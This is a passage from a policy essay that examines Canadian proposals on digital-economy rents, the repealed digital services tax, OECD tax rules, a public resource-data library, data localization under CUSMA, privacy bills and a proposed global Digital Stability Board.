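DeepMind's sale to Google illustrates the worry about control much better than it supports the exchange-rate argument, since Medhora offers no evidence that a weak pound attracted Google. It also shows how hard it is to decide whether to block a takeover, because a minister in 2014 would have had to recognize the value of a company with no sales. Medhora acknowledges that Google contributed money and expertise, which an independent DeepMind would have needed to find elsewhere. Investors also fund start-ups partly in the hope of selling them,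 so a country that often refuses foreign buyers may end up with fewer start-ups to protect.

### Taxing rents

If a few firms earn large rents, governments can tax them. Medhora expected the digital economy to reverse the recent move away from corporate taxes and towards taxes on consumption. He argued that taxing the source of a rent, whether land or IP, is fair and efficient, and that the money could pay for education and perhaps public transport.

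Land is the clearest example of the efficiency claim. The car park beside the stadium would stay open even if the government took half its extra income from match days, so the tax would raise money without reducing the number of parking spaces.

IP is different because someone has to create it, and most attempts fail. Suppose investors fund ten projects that cost 10 each. Nine return nothing and one returns 120. The total gain is only 20, although the winner's profit of 110 looks like an enormous rent. A 50 percent tax on that profit, with no relief for the failures, takes 55 and leaves the investors 35 worse off than if they had not invested, so they will not invest next time. With full relief, they deduct the 90 lost on the other nine projects, pay 10 in tax and keep 10.

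Relief for losses therefore matters as much as the tax rate, and it also affects who can compete. A large company that runs all ten projects can deduct its losses on the failures from its other profits, while nine failed start-ups have no profits to deduct theirs from. Without refunds for losses, a tax meant to limit dominant firms could give them an advantage over small ones. Medhora lists a high risk of failure among the features of the digital economy, but he does not connect it to his tax proposal.

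Governments could also create less rent to begin with. Medhora describes the benefits of IP protection as a bell curve, in which more protection helps up to a point and then does harm. Shorter or narrower rights would reduce some rents without a new tax, but would do little about rents from network effects.

### Canada's digital services tax and the OECD deal

Canada tried a cruder approach, a digital services tax of 3 percent on the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. A company with C$100 million in taxable revenue owed C$3 million whether it made a C$50 million profit or lost money, so the tax was a poor way to tax rents. But it was easier to apply, because a multinational can move its profits to a tax haven much more easily than its Canadian customers. In his brief, Medhora called for taxes on rents and cooperation between countries, but did not propose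 a tax of this kind.

Canada's digital services tax took effect in June 2024 and applied to revenue back to 2022. In 2023, the Parliamentary Budget Officer projected that it would raise C$7.2 billion over five years, according to Unpublished's *CRA refunding $647 million collected from repealed digital service tax* (2026). American business groups called the tax discriminatory, and President Donald Trump cut off trade talks over it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney dropped the tax in June 2025 to restart those talks. Wealth Professional's *CRA holds refunds as Carney scraps digital tax in US trade push* reports that he announced the decision one day before the first payment was due.

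The Parliament of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026), which became law on 26 March 2026, repealed the digital services tax with effect from June 2024 and ordered refunds with interest for companies that had already paid. Bloomberg Tax reported in *Canada Set to Complete Refunds of Defunct Digital Services Tax* (2026) that the Canada Revenue Agency had collected about C$647 million and expected to finish repaying it on 30 April. The agency had also received C$30 million to administer the tax, so Canada lost money on it.

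International cooperation has gone only a little better. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has led negotiations on two sets of rules. "Amount A" comes closest to what Canada wanted. It would let countries tax a share of the largest multinationals' profits based on where their customers are. Negotiators missed their deadline for Amount A, though the OECD said that countries were "still at the table", according to International Tax Review's *Amount A deadline passes without agreement*.

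The other set of rules is a global minimum tax of 15 percent. If a multinational's subsidiary pays 5 percent in a tax haven, the parent company's home country can collect the missing 10 percent. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. On 5 January 2026, the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the negotiations agreed to exempt groups with American parents from both top-up taxes, starting with 2026 profits. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement* (2026) explains that the exemption recognizes the United States' own minimum taxes. Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but RSM noted that only the United States qualified at the time.

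The five companies whose market value Medhora cited in 2018 are all American, so the exemption covers the firms whose rents he most wanted governments to tax. This fits Ciuriak's reasoning that dominant data firms bring income from the whole world to their home country, whose politicians therefore defend them when foreign governments try to tax or regulate them. The OECD presents the agreement as a way to keep the minimum tax stable. Critics cited by RegFollower argue that the agreement costs other countries billions in revenue and that momentum for tax reform has moved to the United Nations.

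## A data strategy for Canada and the rules of trade

Competition law and taxes deal mostly with data and profits that large firms already have. The contributors to the 2018 strategy paper were more interested in data that nobody had yet put to use, and in how Canada could collect it before foreign firms did. The CIGI paper gives a national data strategy five goals:

- economic gain from data;
- privacy, which the strategy should respect and if possible improve;
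- an open society and democracy;
- public security;
- institutions, such as information networks, that sustain Canada's national identity.

The case for one framework is that these goals conflict. Suppose a province lets companies train diagnostic software on hospital records. The health ministry hopes for better care and the industry ministry for new firms, while the privacy commissioner worries that someone will identify the patients. If the servers are in the United States, American authorities may also be able to read the records under weaker safeguards than Canadian law requires. A ministry acting alone would probably consider only part of this. A single framework would bring these disputes together but wouldn't settle them, because the contributors don't rank the five goals or name anyone to decide between them.

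### A public library of resource and farm data

The paper's boldest proposal is a publicly owned library of data from mining, energy, forestry and farming that anyone could use. By 2018, Google, Amazon and Facebook had spent a decade collecting data on consumers, but no company had done the same for natural resources. Canada has large, modern mines, wells and farms, and many of their trucks, drills and conveyors already carry sensors. The few companies that collect useful readings keep them for their own use. Pooled data from a hundred mines might include enough breakdowns to train software to predict them, since a single mine may have too few.

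The contributors doubt that the industry would build such a library on its own. Shareholders rarely wait the ten years that Google spent gathering data for self-driving cars, and resource companies often lack the scientists to judge which data is worth collecting. The CIGI paper compares data to the railways and argues that this time the public should own the network.

The contributors' model is an Alberta rule that requires drillers to share data from a well for as long as it operates. A newcomer can therefore study decades of other companies' drilling data before paying for a well of its own. They suggest adding similar requirements to other licences, so that companies would have to supply data suitable for machine learning.

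This would work best where a government already controls access to the resource. Alberta can demand well data because nobody may drill without a licence, and it could ask the same of a mine or a logging company on public land. A farmer needs no licence to harvest a field, and the tractor's manufacturer may hold the data. Adding farm data to the library would therefore require a new law, or payments large enough to persuade farmers and manufacturers to join. Farmers might have good reason to refuse, since a landlord could use a tenant's yields to decide how much to raise the rent. The paper does not estimate what the library would cost.

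The contributors want common standards for health data so that clinics, hospitals and provinces can exchange records securely. They predict that discoveries from big data will eventually outnumber those from conventional research by 1,000 to 1, but cite no evidence. They advise cities to buy technology with open standards, because a city whose traffic lights work with only one company's software has little bargaining power when the contract ends. They also found federal departments buying the same data sets separately. They propose a larger role for Statistics Canada, whose head was one of the contributors.

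### The patent figures

The paper's evidence that Canada fails to profit from its own ideas comes from IP rather than data. Canadian businesses spent 0.88 percent of GDP on research and development, against an OECD average of 1.64 percent. The contributors also compared machine-learning patents over ten years:

| Holder | Machine-learning patents |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,030 |
| IBM | 580 |
| Intellectual Ventures, a firm known for enforcing patents | 50 |
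| All Canadian firms, research institutions and individuals | 48 |

The CIGI paper doesn't make clear whether these are granted patents or applications. It also dates the count to July 2017 but credits it to a magazine article from April 2017, so one of the dates must be wrong. A comparison with Sweden or Australia would have been more informative than one with Microsoft. Still, 48 is very low for a country whose universities did pioneering work in AI, and it supports the complaint that foreign companies own much of what Canadians invent.

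The patent figures support the remedies the contributors propose for IP itself, rather than restrictions on Canada's data. Those remedies include better training and a bigger part in setting technical standards. If a standard for farm sensors relies on a patented method, every manufacturer has to pay the patent's owner, so it matters whether Canadians help engineers choose the method.

### Open data and foreign competitors

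The contributors complain that Canada "effectively gives away its data" in trade treaties, and they warn against conceding too much to foreign competitors. Yet anyone, including those competitors, could use their open library. John Deere could combine it with the farm data it already collects, and might gain more from it than any Canadian start-up.

This problem is easy to miss in Alberta's example because oil deposits can't be moved. A Texan company that learns from Alberta's well data must still drill in Alberta, hire people there and pay royalties. But a company that trains harvesting software on Canadian farm data can sell it from anywhere, and Canadian farmers may end up paying for software built with their own records. Open data is therefore safest when companies have to operate in Canada to profit from it.

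Where it does not, the library could set conditions of access. It could admit only Canadian companies, but a foreign firm can open a Canadian subsidiary in a few weeks, and discrimination by nationality risks a trade dispute. Fees are more practical. The contributors mention providing some data below the market price, and the library could charge large commercial users while giving researchers and small firms free access. It could also keep the raw data on its own computers and let users train models there, which would protect farmers' privacy and leave a record of who used which data.

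Reciprocity is probably the best condition for farm data. Any company that uses the library would have to deposit the comparable data it collects in Canada. The rule would treat Canadian and foreign firms alike, and firms with the most data would have to contribute the most. John Deere might stay out, but then it could not benefit from the library. The rule would be hard to enforce because the library's managers would need to know what data a company has to tell whether any was missing.

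### Why the contributors wanted room to regulate

Canada was renegotiating the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) when the paper appeared. The contributors argued that treaties last for decades, but nobody can know what data policy Canada will need even five or ten years ahead. They advised negotiators to keep as much freedom to regulate as possible.

To illustrate the argument with numbers, suppose a promise never to keep a certain kind of data in Canada is worth 10 to Canadian exporters. Suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that the country will later need to keep that data, and that the promise would then lead to a loss of 100. The expected loss is 20, so Canada should refuse. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected loss is 5, and Canada should sign. Uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether Canada should sign, and the contributors estimate neither the chance nor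 the loss.

They also defended some data localization, meaning laws that require companies to store or process certain data inside the country. They wanted sensitive data to be both stored and routed domestically. Their main reason was security, because American constitutional protections do not cover the data of Canadians outside the United States. They added that localization would help domestic data industries, and that without some of it small countries might get no commercial benefit from their data.

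The CIGI paper accepts several arguments against data localization. Russia and China use it for censorship and political control, nationalist movements elsewhere might adopt it, and widespread use could split the internet into national pieces. Localization also fails if a company stores data in Toronto but lets contractors abroad work on it. The contributors answer that localization is not wrong just because Russia and China use it, and that a narrow rule for sensitive data need not threaten an open internet.

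The economic case for the free flow of data is stronger than the paper allows. Suppose a Canadian start-up sells software in 20 countries, and each requires a local server that costs $50,000 a year. The total of $1 million could bankrupt the start-up, while Google could easily afford it. Localization can thus protect the firms that the contributors wanted to challenge, and a country that imposes it has little basis for objecting when others do the same. Location also matters less than who runs the servers. In March 2018, a month after the paper appeared, the United States passed the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities order American companies to hand over data they control even if it is stored abroad, so a server in Montreal offers limited protection if Microsoft or Amazon operates it.

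### What the new North American agreement allows

The Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA) replaced NAFTA in July 2020. Its digital trade chapter gives the contributors much less than they asked for:

- Article 19.11 bars governments from restricting transfers of data across borders for business, including personal data. A government may make an exception for a legitimate public policy aim if the restriction is no greater than necessary and is not disguised protectionism.
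- Article 19.12 bars governments from requiring a company to use or locate computing facilities in the country as a condition of doing business there. It has no public policy exception of its own.
- The chapter does not cover government procurement, and most of it does not cover data that a government holds or that others process for it.

The missing exception in the second rule matters because the Trans-Pacific trade agreement that Canada joined in 2018 contains one. If Canada ordered private hospitals' software suppliers to keep records in the country, it would have to rely on CUSMA's general exceptions and show that it needed the measure. It can still require that tax files or public health records stay in Canada. The exemption that allows this would probably also cover a public data library, so Canada can set conditions on access to the library more freely than it can regulate data held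 by private firms.

CUSMA is also less permanent than the contributors expected a treaty to be. It runs for 16 years, with a joint review after six. The three countries could then extend it for another 16 years or hold annual reviews for up to a decade, according to Global News' *What happens to CUSMA on July 1?* The United States declined to renew on 1 July 2026 (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). The agreement, including its rules on data, stays in force during the annual reviews.

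Separate talks between Canada and the United States have gone badly for most of the year. The News International's *Canada faces pressure as US says trade talks show little progress* (2026) reported in July that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, saw little progress even though Canada had dropped its digital services tax and rolled back its rules on streaming. On 18 August, Greer announced that a deal would include "digital trade alignment". Three days later the talks collapsed, and new American duties took effect the next morning. In *They Already Had Almost Everything* (2026), Barry Appleton, a trade law professor, traces the breakdown to a late American demand about Canadian content on services such as Netflix. By 22 November, Greer considered the two sides "fairly close" to a deal, according to Desai's *U.S., Canada ‘fairly close’ to trade deal* (2026).

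These events support the contributors' wish for flexibility, but they also show the limits of flexibility. A treaty with a review clause gives the stronger country regular chances to ask for more, and Canada's digital policies have been among the first things Canada offered.

Canada has meanwhile turned to Europe. On 30 October 2026, it concluded negotiations with the European Union on its first stand-alone digital trade agreement. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* lists areas the government intends to remain free to regulate, including privacy, public-sector data, procurement and cybersecurity. The text is not yet public, but Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, expects it to follow the EU's agreement with Singapore. His *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement* (2026) describes that agreement as combining free data flows with a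 ban on data localization, and excluding data that a government holds or has others process. If he is right, Canada will have accepted much the same terms from Europe as from the United States, leaving it free to regulate government data but with little freedom to regulate other data.

### What Canada has done since 2018

Canada published a Digital Charter in May 2019, after the consultations begun the previous summer. The Charter lists ten principles and is not a law. The principles include control over personal data, portability, a level playing field for business and the defence of democracy, so they overlap substantially with the strategy paper's five goals.

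Many people were making similar requests, so that overlap does not show that Medhora or the paper influenced the government. Teresa Scassa, who contributed to the paper, was still calling for a national data strategy in Policy Options in 2019. She wanted the government to start with a statement of values drawn from human rights law and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. She also warned that Europe might restrict data flows to Canada if Canadian privacy law remained too weak, so better privacy protection is also an economic measure.

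Turning the principles into law has been much harder. A privacy bill introduced in 2020 died when the government called an election the next year. Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, combined a new privacy law, a tribunal to hear privacy cases, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. Critics objected that the AI part left most of the important definitions to later regulations. The bill died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session.

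Bill C-27 came closer than any other Canadian bill to the single framework the contributors wanted. Because it combined privacy and AI, people who supported the privacy law had to wait while Parliament argued about AI. But the narrower bill of 2020 also failed, so combining the subjects cannot fully explain why C-27 failed.

On 15 June 2026, the government introduced Bill C-36, its third attempt to update the private-sector privacy law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa to introduce privacy, clean drinking water legislation this week*). The bill would recognize privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for children's data (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion*). It was still before Parliament in September.

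Reports differ on the penalties in Bill C-36. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) gives a maximum of $25 million or 5 percent of global revenue, while Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) gives $10 million or 3 percent. Both may be right about different parts of the bill, since Bill C-27 had both levels, the lower for administrative penalties and the higher for the worst offences. According to Parliament Audit, the law is not expected to take effect until about 2030, which would be twelve years after the strategy paper called urgently for a framework.

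Spending on computing has moved faster. In December 2024, the government announced a C$2 billion strategy to give Canadian researchers and companies more domestic computing power for AI. The 2025 budget added C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure under Canadian control. Canada now also has a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, which Bill C-36 helps to carry out, according to *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026). The word "sovereignty", which the contributors used in 2018 for control over data and networks, has become common in Ottawa since the trade conflict with the United States began. But the compute strategy and the budget money pay mainly for machines, whereas the contributors' boldest idea was a public stock of data to use on them.

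### A "Bretton Woods" for technology

Medhora has argued since 2017 that national policy is only the starting point. In that year's CIGI epilogue, he called for a "Bretton Woods" moment and also invoked San Francisco, where governments founded the United Nations in 1945. He suggested starting with the G20, a forum of the largest economies, because China and India were becoming producers of IP but still wanted rules that served poorer countries.

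*A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies* (Fay and Medhora 2021) described an institution, which the epilogue had not done four years earlier. Fay and Medhora divided the digital world into three spheres. The United States favours its companies and open data flows, the European Union regulates to protect individuals, and China keeps data at home and builds national champions. Most other countries have to choose a sphere without any say in its rules.

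They proposed that the G20 create the Digital Stability Board that Fay had first suggested in 2019. The model was the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up during the financial crisis to coordinate the reform of bank regulation. The new board would have five tasks:

1. coordinate international rules and standards for data, AI and platforms, on matters from privacy to election integrity;
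2. monitor whether countries and platforms follow them;
3. assess risks in the digital economy, with access to the platforms' data and algorithms;
4. test new forms of regulation on a small scale;
5. pass its findings to other international bodies and to national governments.

Fay and Medhora would start with technical standards, since several organizations already write them without much coordination. The board would not need a treaty, and countries could vary the rules to suit their own values. This partly answers an objection implied by the strategy paper's reasoning, that a global agreement would take away the flexibility Canada needs. It also means a powerful country could ignore the board.

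The comparison with banking is helpful, but it makes the proposal look more feasible than it was. Bank supervisors already had the right to inspect banks' books before 2008, and the crisis frightened every large government at the same time. Few countries had similar powers over platforms in 2021, and the United States had less reason to want them because most of the largest platforms were American. Fay and Medhora expected the platforms to resist opening their algorithms. They also cited the G20's push for a global digital tax as a sign that the G20 was ready to act, but those negotiations ended with American companies exempt from the minimum tax.

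The United Nations has since taken on some of the work they wanted done. Its members adopted a Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and in August 2025 they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular intergovernmental dialogue on AI governance. The panel's job of assessing risks resembles the board's third task, although there is no evidence that the idea came from Fay and Medhora. The panel cannot make companies open their data or algorithms, which Fay and Medhora considered necessary to assess those risks.
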